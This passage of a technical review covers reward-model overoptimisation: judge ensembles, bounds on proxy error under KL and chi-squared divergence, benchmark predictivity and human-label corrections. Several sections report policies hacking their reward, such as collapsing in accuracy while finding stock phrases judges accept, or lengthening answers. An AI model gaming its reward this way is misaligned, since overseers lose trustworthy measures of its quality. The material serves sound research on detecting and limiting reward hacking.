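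Judges that differ only in their training seed add even less. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, trained two such Qwen judges, and adding the second increased a panel's effective size (the number of independent judges it is equivalent to) by just 0.11. They also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different developers. On one benchmark, these judges were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three had an effective size of 1.41. Adding weaker open models to a panel of frontier judges made it more independent, but the three frontier judges alone had a more accurate majority vote (93.3% against 91.5%).

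Taking the median doesn't remove errors that most judges share. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of three LLM judges matched another model's wrong answer on 73 of that model's 84 most confident errors. Some of these could be mistakes in the reference labels.

A policy can also learn to exploit a panel of evaluators. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on grade-school mathematics. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. With one evaluator, accuracy rose above 90%, but in longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. Averaging the reward over four evaluators from different developers made it smoother. Averaging logarithms is a fairly cautious rule, since one evaluator that is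 nearly certain of "No" lowers the average sharply, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy found stock phrases that most of the evaluators accepted. Telling the evaluator the correct answer on 1% of the training prompts largely prevented the collapse.

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu and colleagues first trained on the plain average of ratings from two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1. This gave a health-benchmark score of 0.307, which was between the 0.296 and 0.338 from training on each judge alone, and below the 0.339 from the best single judge, GPT-4o mini. To improve on this, they gave a judge more weight when it was confident, as measured by the probabilities it assigned to each possible rating. They also neutralised any response on which the judges' ratings were far apart by giving it the average reward of the other responses to that prompt.

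With DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini as judges, the two changes together raised the score to 0.364, compared with 0.330 for confidence weighting alone and 0.295 for neutralising disputed responses alone.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. The 95% interval for the best score, 0.353 to 0.374, accounts for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs, which may be large. In one comparison, a slightly looser disagreement threshold lowered the score from 0.330 to 0.273, although it changed the treatment of only about 3% of responses. On a set of difficult science questions, where Liu and colleagues trained with five seeds, the ensemble's advantage over the best single judge (0.412 against 0.406) was not statistically significant.

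GPT-4o mini had also graded these health responses, so Liu and colleagues regraded the same responses with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another developer. The score of the policy trained against GPT-4o mini alone dropped from 0.339 to 0.308, while that of the policy trained against DeepSeek dropped only from 0.338 to 0.332. Some of the first policy's original score therefore seems to have come from using the same model for training and grading. The ensemble's policy dropped from 0.364 to 0.355 but still scored highest, although GPT-4o mini had supplied part of its reward.

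Afrin and Shihab compared combination rules more directly, using five reward models that each chose among 32 answers to grade-school mathematics problems. On 120 test problems, choosing by the plain mean gave a correct answer 12 times, although at least one of the 32 answers was correct on 44 problems. The best single model chose correctly 9 times. None of the more elaborate rules, including the minimum and a spread penalty, was significantly better than the mean, but with so few correct answers, the comparison could have missed modest differences.

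A panel of judges can be used for evaluation alone, without being used in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains against one judge and checks the results with the unanimous verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on each rubric criterion. Requiring unanimity is the yes-or-no equivalent of taking the minimum score, so it filters out mistakes that only one or two of the judges make. The paper treats the panel as a stronger reference rather than as the truth.

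### Disagreement as a warning

The spread of the members' scores understates the error in their mean because it leaves out the error they share. In the Gaussian example, the private errors of five members give the mean a standard error of √(0.4/5), or 0.28, and so a 95% interval of 0.55 points either way. The mean's actual error has a standard deviation of √0.68, or 0.82, so the interval would contain the true reward for only about half of randomly chosen responses. For responses selected by best-of-64, where the error averages 1.23, it would do so for only about one in six.

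Comparing the members' average scores over many prompts is even less informative. If the policy was optimised against the mean of five equally good members, all five overrate it by the same amount on average, so their averages would agree almost exactly, at about 3.04, even though the true reward is 1.81.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation based on the judges' scores alone can solve this problem. If the true quality of some responses were lower than assumed, and every judge's error on them were higher by the same amount, the scores would be exactly the same, and so would every measure of disagreement. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence, such as human ratings or checkable answers.

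A rise in disagreement is still a useful warning. When Coste and colleagues trained policies on the mean reward with noisy labels, the variance between members grew to about 2.5 times its starting value, because the policies were moving towards responses on which the members' private errors differed more. With the variance penalty in the reward, the variance grew by about 20%. The penalty protects the policy against private error, but it also makes disagreement a weaker warning, because the policy has learned to avoid responses that the members disagree about and may still be exploiting errors they share.

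Two models can also disagree because one grades more strictly than the other. In four further training runs, Liu and colleagues' filter removed about a quarter of the responses, and GPT-4o mini had rated 99.6% of those higher than the other grader, a newer DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek model applied the rubrics more strictly, so the filter removed most of these responses because of a predictable difference in leniency.

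Low correlation between judges doesn't guarantee reliable majority decisions either. In an experiment, Hossain and colleagues altered the reference labels so that errors were concentrated in one group of judges. The correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the ten judges appeared equivalent to six independent ones instead of 3.4, but their majority decisions became less reliable.

Teams can use disagreement among judges to decide which responses people should check first, but they also need to check some responses on which all the judges agree. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on about 29 of them. A team that sent only disputed items to human raters would have missed those errors.

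## Can accuracy measured before optimisation bound the error after it?

Human ratings, which a team can collect before training starts, can reveal errors that every reward model shares. The team has people rate a sample of the starting policy's responses and measures how far the reward model's scores are from those ratings. The optimised policy produces different responses, so this measurement does not directly show how far to trust its score. Two standard inequalities limit how much the average error can grow, given how far the policy moves from its starting point and how the error was distributed there.

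### Two bounds on the average error

The error is e(x, y) = r(x, y) − t(x, y), shifted so that it averages zero over the starting policy's responses to each prompt. Its average under the optimised policy π is then the measured gain minus the true gain.

The first bound uses KL divergence. For any positive number λ,

λ · (average of e under π) ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀) + log(average of e^(λe) under π₀)

This is the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, and its last term depends on the error's tails. An error is sub-Gaussian with scale s if that term is at most λ²s²/2 for every λ. A normal error with standard deviation s meets this limit exactly. Dividing both sides by λ and choosing the most favourable value, λ = √(2 · KL)/s, gives

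average error under π ≤ s · √(2 · KL)

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* proves a bound on the reward in terms of KL divergence, and the same proof works for the reward model's error. Russo and Zou's bound on the bias of a data analysis has the same form, with mutual information in place of KL divergence.

The second bound requires only that the error has a finite variance. Let w be the ratio of a response's probability under π to its probability under π₀. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of (w − 1)² under π₀. The average error under π equals the average of (w − 1) · e under π₀, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

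average error under π ≤ √(χ² · Var(e))

Chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive than KL divergence to large increases in a response's probability. Let w be the response's probability after optimisation divided by its probability before. Over the optimised policy's responses, KL divergence is the average of log w, and chi-squared divergence is the average of w − 1. A response that has become 1,000 times as likely counts as 6.9 in the first average and 999 in the second.

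### From best-of-64 to reinforcement learning

For best-of-n, the chi-squared divergence is at most (n−1)²/(2n−1). This bound and the earlier one on KL divergence both assume that selection doesn't change the relative probabilities of responses with equal scores, which is true if ties are broken at random.

The table gives the largest average error each bound allows, in standard deviations of the starting error. The KL column assumes that s equals that standard deviation, as it does when the error is normally distributed. The third column shows the average error if the true reward were constant and best-of-n selected purely on normal error. A policy's chi-squared divergence is at least e^KL − 1, which gives the minimum values in the last three rows.

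| Policy | KL, nats | Selecting on normal error alone | KL bound | Chi-squared bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 2.69 |
| Best-of-64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 5.59 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 22.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 | | 4.47 | at least 148 |
| Reinforcement learning | 50 | | 10 | at least 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Reinforcement learning | 200 | | 20 | at least 2 × 10⁴³ |

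For best-of-n with normal errors, the KL bound is only slightly too high. In the earlier Gaussian example, where the true reward and the error both have a variance of 1, best-of-64 raises the proxy's score by 3.31. Under the KL bound, at most 2.52 of that can be error, so the true reward must rise by at least 0.79. It actually rises by 1.66. The chi-squared bound allows an error of 5.59, more than the whole gain, so it doesn't guarantee any rise in the true reward. For best-of-4, both bounds guarantee a true gain of about 0.3, and the actual gain is 0.73.

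The chi-squared bound is higher because it holds for any error distribution, and some distributions do reach it. For best-of-64, the worst case is a reward model that underrates about 94% of responses by at most 0.18 standard deviations and overrates the rest by up to 11. If the true reward were the same for every response, best-of-64 would then have an average error of 5.59 standard deviations, which equals the bound.

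Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further. In Wolf and colleagues' first training round, the gold score fell below its starting value at about 200 nats. At that distance, the KL bound guarantees an improvement only if the measured gain exceeds 20 standard deviations of the error. The bound can't be lowered for normal errors, because shifting a normal error by 20 standard deviations takes exactly 200 nats. The bound is probably far too pessimistic for a typical run, because it is reached only if all of the policy's movement goes into increasing the error. Much of the movement may instead change wording that the reward model ignores, but the KL divergence doesn't show how much.

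Limiting the range of the scores doesn't help much. If scores and true rewards both lie between 0 and 1, the error lies between −1 and 1, and s is at most 1. With s = 1, the KL bound reaches 1 at half a nat, which is less than the KL divergence of best-of-4 sampling. A much stronger assumption, that the error is at most ε in magnitude on every possible response, would limit the change in average error to 2ε however far the policy moves. But nobody can check every possible response.

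### When the error has a heavy tail

The KL bound fails completely if the error has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues proved that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average error and, at the same time, an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The policies in their proof produce extreme errors more often, but still rarely.

Suppose the error exceeds t points with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1, so its standard deviation is 0.87. Errors above 1,000 points then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them in 1% of its responses, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average error by about 15 points with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. A policy that instead produces errors above a million points once in 100,000 responses has the same average error with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the error were sub-Gaussian with s = 0.87, a KL divergence of 0.15 nats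 could raise the average by at most 0.48 points.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a KL penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence. They also found no clear evidence of heavy tails when they tested two open reward models.

Light tails limit the error but don't ensure that the true reward keeps rising. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, but the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors. As selection gets stricter, the average true reward approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among overrated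 responses, those with a true reward near 1 need the least error to reach a high score.)

Any value of s is partly an assumption, because no finite sample can establish how the tail behaves. If none of m sampled responses has a particular flaw, the team can be 95% confident only that the flaw's rate is below about 3/m. For 16,000 responses, the number Kwa and colleagues generated with Llama, this limit is one in 5,300. A policy that always produced a flaw this rare would have a KL divergence of 8.6 nats, and one that produced it half the time would need only 3.6, slightly more than best-of-64. Each additional nat multiplies the required sample by 2.7, so ruling out flaws that a policy could always produce at 200 nats would take about 10⁸⁷ responses. People would have to rate all of them, because nobody can tell from the scores alone which ones are wrong.

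### What a chi-squared penalty offers

A chi-squared penalty would detect both policies in the heavy-tail example, whose chi-squared divergences are about 100,000 and 100 million. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turned this sensitivity into a guarantee. Their main assumption is that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ on the starting policy's behaviour. They also require that the optimised policy never does anything to which the starting policy gives zero probability. If σ_t and σ_r are the standard deviations of the true reward and the proxy's score under the starting policy, then

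(true gain)/σ_t ≥ (1/ρ) · [(proxy's gain)/σ_r − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

This is because the standardised score is the sum of ρ times the standardised true reward and an uncorrelated remainder with variance 1 − ρ², and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits how much the remainder can rise. The argument doesn't require a light tail or an error independent of quality.

The result suggests training the policy to maximise its proxy score minus σ_r√(1 − ρ²) times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. If the right-hand side of the inequality is positive after training, the true reward has improved, but there may be no policy for which it is positive. In the Gaussian example, where ρ is 0.71, the inequality guarantees a true gain of about 0.3 for best-of-4 and nothing for best-of-16. Keeping the chi-squared divergence below 100 keeps the KL divergence below about 4.6 nats, so the guarantee is useful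 only for small changes to the policy.

The team also has to estimate the correlation from human ratings of the starting policy's responses. If scores and ratings have a limited range, an ordinary sample is enough, because a flaw too rare to appear in it can't contribute much to the variance. If scores are unlimited, an extremely rare error can dominate the variance, and the sample may miss it.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on a language model, using a larger reward model as the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave a median of 16.81 over five seeds, and the best chi-squared penalty gave 16.94. This difference is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds under the KL penalty, which was 0.27. For each penalty, they reported results at the strength that gave the highest true reward, which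 a developer couldn't identify without access to the true reward. They did not train directly on the larger model's scores because they found that, with enough optimisation, a policy could exploit that model too. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) bases another training method on the same definition of a proxy.

### Coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) asked in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* how good a policy can be when the only guarantee is that the reward model is accurate on the starting policy's responses. They assumed that scores and true rewards lie between 0 and some maximum. For a given prompt, ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the starting policy's responses. The coverage coefficient C of a better policy is 1 plus its chi-squared divergence from the starting policy. If the better policy always gives a kind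 of answer that the starting policy gives one time in 16, C is 16.

They prove that when C is at least 16, no method can guarantee a true reward less than ¼ · ε√C below the better policy's. For any method, some combination of true reward and reward model fits the measured accuracy and produces a shortfall at least that large. If the typical error ε is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and C is 16, no method can guarantee a shortfall below 0.05.

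The bound on best-of-n's shortfall is larger and has two parts. The first shrinks roughly as C/n, because more samples make it likelier that one is as good as the better policy's answers. The second grows as ε√n, because more samples also make it likelier that one has a large error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the best n is (C/ε)^(2/3), or about 47 in this example, which gives a bound of order (Cε²)^(1/3), or 0.34. The best possible methods achieve a shortfall of order ε√C, or 0.20. Huang and colleagues constructed cases in which best-of-n does as badly as its bound allows, so a better proof wouldn't remove the difference.

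Their alternative method draws many responses and accepts each with a probability that depends on its score, so that the result approximates the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. That policy gives zero probability to responses below a cutoff score. Above the cutoff, a response's probability relative to the starting policy rises linearly with its score, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. The method reaches the best possible order of shortfall, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as it draws more samples. To reach that order, a developer must set the penalty strength based on both C and ε, which are usually unknown. On grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the new method's accuracy did not fall.

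### Do benchmark scores predict the resulting policy?

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons from their own held-out data or a public benchmark. In the Gaussian model, accuracy would be all they needed. If the score's correlation with the true reward is ρ, it ranks a random pair correctly with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, and best-of-n achieves a fraction ρ of the gain it would get by selecting on the true reward. An accuracy of 75% would therefore bring 71% of the possible gain, and 90% would bring 95%.

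In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well accuracy predicts this fraction. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, with a different share of the labels reversed for each. They used each model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the fraction of the gain it achieved was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. The correlations might be lower for reward models in general, since these ten shared a pretrained network and differed mainly in label noise.

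The proxy's accuracy predicted PPO results best when it was measured on pairs of top-ranked and middling responses. For best-of-n, pairs of middling and poor responses worked better. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO optimises more aggressively, so the proxy's accuracy among the best responses matters more.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) shows a sharper contrast between the two methods. In most of the benchmark's tasks, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, the average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling, though the scores covered a wide range, which tends to raise a correlation. Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies if they came from the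 same line of models as the policy and had been trained on similar prompts. Without that match, even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy. These results use the best intermediate checkpoint of each run, so they may hide overoptimisation later in training.

Reward models with nearly identical accuracy can also produce opposite results. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) trained one policy against each of two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores on three benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 points. Both policies' rewards rose steadily, but one policy improved on independent tests while the other collapsed.

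Lai and colleagues found that RRM-32B chose the right response for the wrong reason more often than Qwen3-14B did. On one benchmark, RRM-32B's explanation didn't match a reference explanation in 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. They therefore proposed counting a verdict as correct only if the explanation also matches. Across the judges they tested, this stricter score correlated with the quality of the trained policies at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

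Much of that contrast seems to come from RRM-32B alone. For the other six judges, the paper's published results give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. Ordinary accuracy was a fair guide for most of the judges but a poor one for RRM-32B, which failed badly. Six or seven judges are too few for precise estimates, and the stricter score depends on Gemini 3 Pro, which was used both to write the reference explanations and to determine which explanations matched.

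Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) similarly reports that reward models with higher scores on the original RewardBench did not always produce policies with higher Arena-Hard scores, and that a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more. A policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers. Response lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

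A less accurate judge can produce a better policy. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked judges to rate each rubric criterion either as true or false or on a scale from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the 0-to-10 scale lowered accuracy in all four settings but gave better policies in seven of eight comparisons. Finer ratings produce fewer ties, and a policy learns nothing from a group of responses that all receive the same reward. Many of the improvements were small, and the evaluator, GPT-OSS-120B, is a larger model from the judge's family and may have favoured policies trained on that judge's ratings.

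Newer measures are designed to count only the errors that matter for training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some ranking errors are harmless or even helpful during reinforcement learning. Its measures weight errors by how harmful they are and usually predict policy quality better than plain accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports a higher correlation with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks.

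These correlations help a team choose a reward model, but the team can't use them to estimate the true gain from a measured gain of, say, 1.5 points. Even a benchmark that ranked reward models perfectly wouldn't show how much to subtract from a policy's score.

### Predicting which errors a policy will exploit

The theoretical bounds cover every policy within a given distance, including many that training would never reach. Reinforcement learning can reward a flawed response only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this to predict which of a judge's known weaknesses a policy would exploit first. For each type of flawed response, they multiplied the rate at which the starting policy produced it by the rate at which the judge accepted it.

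A policy learned to exploit its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The type it exploited first had the highest product in all 12, but the highest rate of wrong acceptance in only 6. Ordinary accuracy predicted exploitation poorly. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs, but the less accurate judge in only one run.

At first, the policy in these experiments gave responses of the relevant types only 19 times in 174,760, too rarely for training to reinforce them within 300 steps. The researchers therefore made them more common artificially, by first fine-tuning the policy on examples of each type. The method also requires a list of possible weaknesses, so it misses any that nobody has thought of.

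The predictions cover only the first weakness a policy exploits. In several runs, the policy later switched to a type of response that the judge accepted more often, although that type had a lower product at the start. By then, the rates measured on the starting policy no longer described what the policy was likely to produce.

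## What can fresh human labels guarantee?

A team can score an optimised policy without assuming anything about its reward model. Once training has stopped, the team draws new prompts at random from the intended use and asks people to judge the policy's answers. The average judgement is unbiased no matter which errors in the reward model the policy learned to exploit, and a standard inequality gives its margin of error.

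### Labels on the finished policy's outputs

Suppose each label is 1 if a rater prefers the policy's response to a fixed baseline's and 0 otherwise. The policy's true win rate is the average label over all the prompts and raters the team might have drawn. If the team fixes the policy before drawing the prompts, the n labels are independent and each has the true win rate as its expected value, so the earlier Hoeffding bound for queries fixed in advance applies.

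For an error of at most 3 percentage points at 95% confidence, n must be ln 40 / (2 × 0.03²), or about 2,050 labels. If the same guarantee must hold for 20 policies at once, ln 800 replaces ln 40, and each policy needs about 3,700 labels. That is only 81% more per policy, but the total is about 74,000 because people have to judge each policy's own responses.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any sample size and any true win rate, which makes it conservative. With the usual normal approximation, about 1,070 labels are enough for one policy.

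These figures assume one label per prompt, since several ratings of the same pair of responses are partly redundant. If the win rate is near 50%, the 73% agreement between InstructGPT's labellers implies a correlation of 0.46 between their labels. With that correlation, the 12,000 ratings in Llama 2's human evaluation, three for each prompt, would give only about as much precision as 6,250 ratings on separate prompts.

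The guarantee covers the average judgement of raters like those who gave the labels, on prompts like those they saw, for the exact policy they judged. If raters consistently prefer confident wrong answers, more labels will measure that preference more precisely without correcting it. The win rate may also differ for users who ask other questions. Further training, a new system prompt or a different sampling temperature produces a new policy, and the old labels don't apply to it. A good average can also hide rare but serious failures.

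### Correcting the reward model with a few labels

The reward model can still help, even if the policy was optimised against it. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues show how to combine many cheap predictions with a few real observations and obtain valid confidence intervals, with no assumption about the model that makes the predictions. Applied to a win rate, the method has four steps:

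1. The policy answers N new prompts, and the reward model decides whether each response beats the baseline's.
2. On n further prompts from the same population, both people and the reward model make that decision.
3. The team subtracts the reward model's average on these n prompts from the people's average.
4. It adds the difference to the reward model's average from step 1.

Write f for the reward model's verdict and h for the human label. The estimate is

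(average of f over the N prompts) + (average of h − f over the n prompts)

Suppose the reward model picks the policy's response on 72% of 20,000 prompts. On 1,000 other prompts, the reward model picks the policy's response 71% of the time and people pick it 58% of the time. The correction is 58 − 71 = −13 percentage points, so the estimated win rate is 72 − 13 = 59%.

The estimate is unbiased because the reward model's average is added once and subtracted once, so its expected value cancels. This holds however badly the policy has exploited the reward model. Training the reward model on the n labels would bias the estimate, because its errors on those prompts would then be smaller than on the others. With its sign reversed, the correction is also a direct estimate of how much the reward model overestimates the win rate, here 13 points.

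If the reward model is a poor predictor, subtracting its verdicts adds noise. A weight λ on its verdicts solves this:

λ · (average of f over the N prompts) + (average of h − λf over the n prompts)

As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out, this estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the predictions are biased. Setting λ to 0 uses the human labels alone, and setting it to 1 gives the four steps above. If N is very large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second term, whose variance is

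(Var(h) − 2λ · Cov(h, f) + λ² · Var(f)) / n

This is smallest when λ = Cov(h, f)/Var(f), which gives

Var(h) · (1 − ρ²) / n

where ρ is the correlation between the human labels and the reward model's verdicts. The team therefore needs only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the labels it would need without the reward model. For a smaller N, the share saved is ρ² · N/(N + n).

The table shows the number of labels needed for a margin of 3 points at 95% confidence, using the normal approximation and assuming a win rate near 50% and a very large N.

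| Correlation | Share of labels saved | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1,070 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 1,020 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 800 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 540 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 200 |

The weight λ matters most when the correlation is low. With a correlation of 0.2 and equal variances, setting λ to 1 would give 1.6 times the variance of using the human labels alone. A team can estimate the best λ from the same labels, and the bias this introduces is negligible with several hundred labels.

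The saving appears only in intervals that use the measured variance. Hoeffding's inequality uses the range of possible values instead, and because h − λf has a wider range than h, the inequality would give a wider margin.

### Why optimisation shrinks the saving

A reward model whose scores correlate well with human judgements on ordinary responses may correlate poorly on responses from a policy trained against it. Optimisation makes the scores uniformly high, while the true quality of the responses still varies a good deal.

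The earlier Gaussian example of shared and private error shows the size of this effect. The table gives the share of labels that each evaluator's predictions save on responses chosen by the proxy, assuming that people report the true reward without noise.

| Source of predictions | No selection | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy | 50% | 33% | 23% | 17% |
| A sibling reward model | 50% | 35% | 27% | 22% |
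| An equally accurate model with independent errors | 50% | 43% | 39% | 38% |

All three evaluators are equally accurate before selection, but under best-of-64 the independent one saves more than twice as many labels as the proxy. So when human labels correct the bias, the evaluator's independence still affects how many labels the estimate needs, but not whether the estimate is valid.

Exploitation of the judge can remove almost all of the saving in human labels. In Wang's runs on grade-school mathematics, using the verdicts of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge would at first have saved about 11% of the labels, assuming the judge accepted 80% of correct answers as intended. By step 150 it accepted 91% of answers, although only 25% of all answers were correct. Even if it accepted every correct answer, the correlation between its verdicts and correctness could then be no higher than 0.18,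 and the saving no more than about 3%. A judge that accepts every answer saves no labels, because its verdict is always the same. Teams should therefore measure the correlation on the new policy's responses rather than reuse a figure from an earlier policy.

### The factor-of-two limit

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit for the case where both the true label and the judge's verdict are yes or no. With random samples, no unbiased method that treats the scoring as a black box has a lower variance than prediction-powered inference with the best weight. Such methods can therefore reduce the number of human labels needed for a given precision by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels.

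The main theorem shows that ρ² is at most ½ if the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. The judge can then at most double the effective number of human labels, however many outputs it scores.

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge is also right 90% of the time. The judge's mistakes are as common as the failures it is supposed to detect. If the judge accepts every answer, it reaches 90% agreement but saves no human labels. If it rejects all the wrong answers and an equal number of right ones, ρ² is 0.44 and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge.

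A win rate near 50% usually falls outside the theorem, because any useful judge agrees with people more than half the time, but the saving is still limited. If people and the judge each prefer the policy half the time, their correlation is 2A − 1, where A is how often they agree. Agreement of 75% saves a quarter of the labels, and saving half requires about 85%. Disagreement among raters also limits the saving. With the 0.46 correlation between raters calculated above, even a model that predicted the exact share of raters who would prefer each response could save only 46% of the labels.

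Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by using one model's answers as the answer key for another. This less than doubled the value of each label, and often added much less, except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' responses, GPT-4's verdicts nearly doubled the value of a label for some models but did not fully double it for any.

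Letting the judge express uncertainty helped a little. When Dorner and colleagues used the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each answer, the value of a label rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, whose accuracy was 5% lower than the judge's. It stayed below two for the strongest models. A judge can save more labels where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where there are enough data to train a specialised evaluator. For example, if the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to eight.

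### Choosing and reporting with the same labels

So far we have assumed that the policy was fixed before anyone collected labels. In practice a team often labels several checkpoints, picks the one with the highest win rate and reports that same win rate. The optimizer's curse then applies to human labels too. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each has 500 labels, the standard error of each win rate is about 2.2 points, and the winner's measured win rate is on average 3.4 points too high. An ordinary 95% interval around it contains the true win rate only about 78% of the time.

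Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, found a similar failure in simulations based on JOBSTART, a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites. The ordinary estimate for the winning site was too high about 85% of the time, and its 95% interval covered the true effect only about 80% of the time. In the real trial, a site in San Jose raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, but a later attempt to copy its programme at 12 other sites found no benefit. Intervals corrected for selection showed that San Jose's lead was too large for selection alone to explain why the later attempt found no benefit.

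One correction widens every candidate's interval until all the intervals are likely to contain their true values at once, so the winner's interval is valid whichever candidate wins. For the ten checkpoints, the margin of error grows from 4.4 points to 6.3 under the normal approximation. The correction makes intervals wider than necessary when most candidates have no real chance of winning.

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) reduces the waste with the zoom correction, which allocates almost none of the permitted error probability to candidates far behind the winner. When the winner is clear enough, the corrected interval approaches the ordinary one. The method works even if the candidates' errors have an unknown correlation. With 500 labels per checkpoint, however, a rival affects the lower end of the winner's interval unless it trails by roughly 20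 points, so the method offers little to a team whose checkpoints are a few points apart.

A conditional correction instead adjusts for how high the winner's estimate would tend to be, given that this candidate won. It changes almost nothing when the winner is far ahead, but its intervals can become very wide when the candidates are close. Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid that keeps the conditional interval within limits set by a simultaneous one. They compared these methods on the choice of neighbourhoods where poor children later earned more. The ordinary intervals were 1.1 percentile points wide on average, the hybrid ones 3.6 and the conditional ones 21.5. The estimated advantage of the chosen neighbourhoods fell from 12.3 points to 10.3 with the hybrid method and 8.2 with the conditional one.

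The simplest correction is to choose with one set of labels and report with another. In the JOBSTART simulations, using half the data for each purpose lowered the average effect of the chosen site by over 25%, because the choice was less reliable. It also left only half of the winning site's data for the estimate. Splitting has much smaller drawbacks when a team evaluates language models, because the team can wait until it has chosen a checkpoint and then use all its reporting labels on that one. It can also select over as many rounds as it likes, without the restrictions of Thresholdout or the Ladder, provided it doesn't use the reporting labels during selection.

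### What two 2026 papers measured

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines prompts that an automatic search had tuned for 11 open-weight models. Its method, SIREN, freezes the search's shortlist of candidates and repeatedly splits a separate pool of questions in two. Each time, it uses one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them, and it averages the results across splits.

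On mathematics and law questions, the highest score on the whole pool exceeded the paper's reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and the search method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points in either direction. Most of this difference comes from how the reference value is defined, rather than from a winner's curse. The reference value describes a rule that picks a candidate at random, with slightly higher probabilities for better ones. Given two candidates with accuracies of 40% and 30%, the rule would pick the better one about 52% of the time under the paper's settings. The reference value is therefore close to the average candidate's accuracy, and the best candidate really is better than that.

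Zhang and colleagues also compared each method with the fresh-data performance of its own rule. By this measure, the average error was 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both correctly identified whether tuning had helped in 165 of 176 cases. With large question pools and short lists, ordinary reporting did little harm. SIREN's confidence intervals treat the completed search as fixed, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the team ran the search again. A team that will deploy a single checkpoint needs the value of that checkpoint, which SIREN's weighted average doesn't provide.

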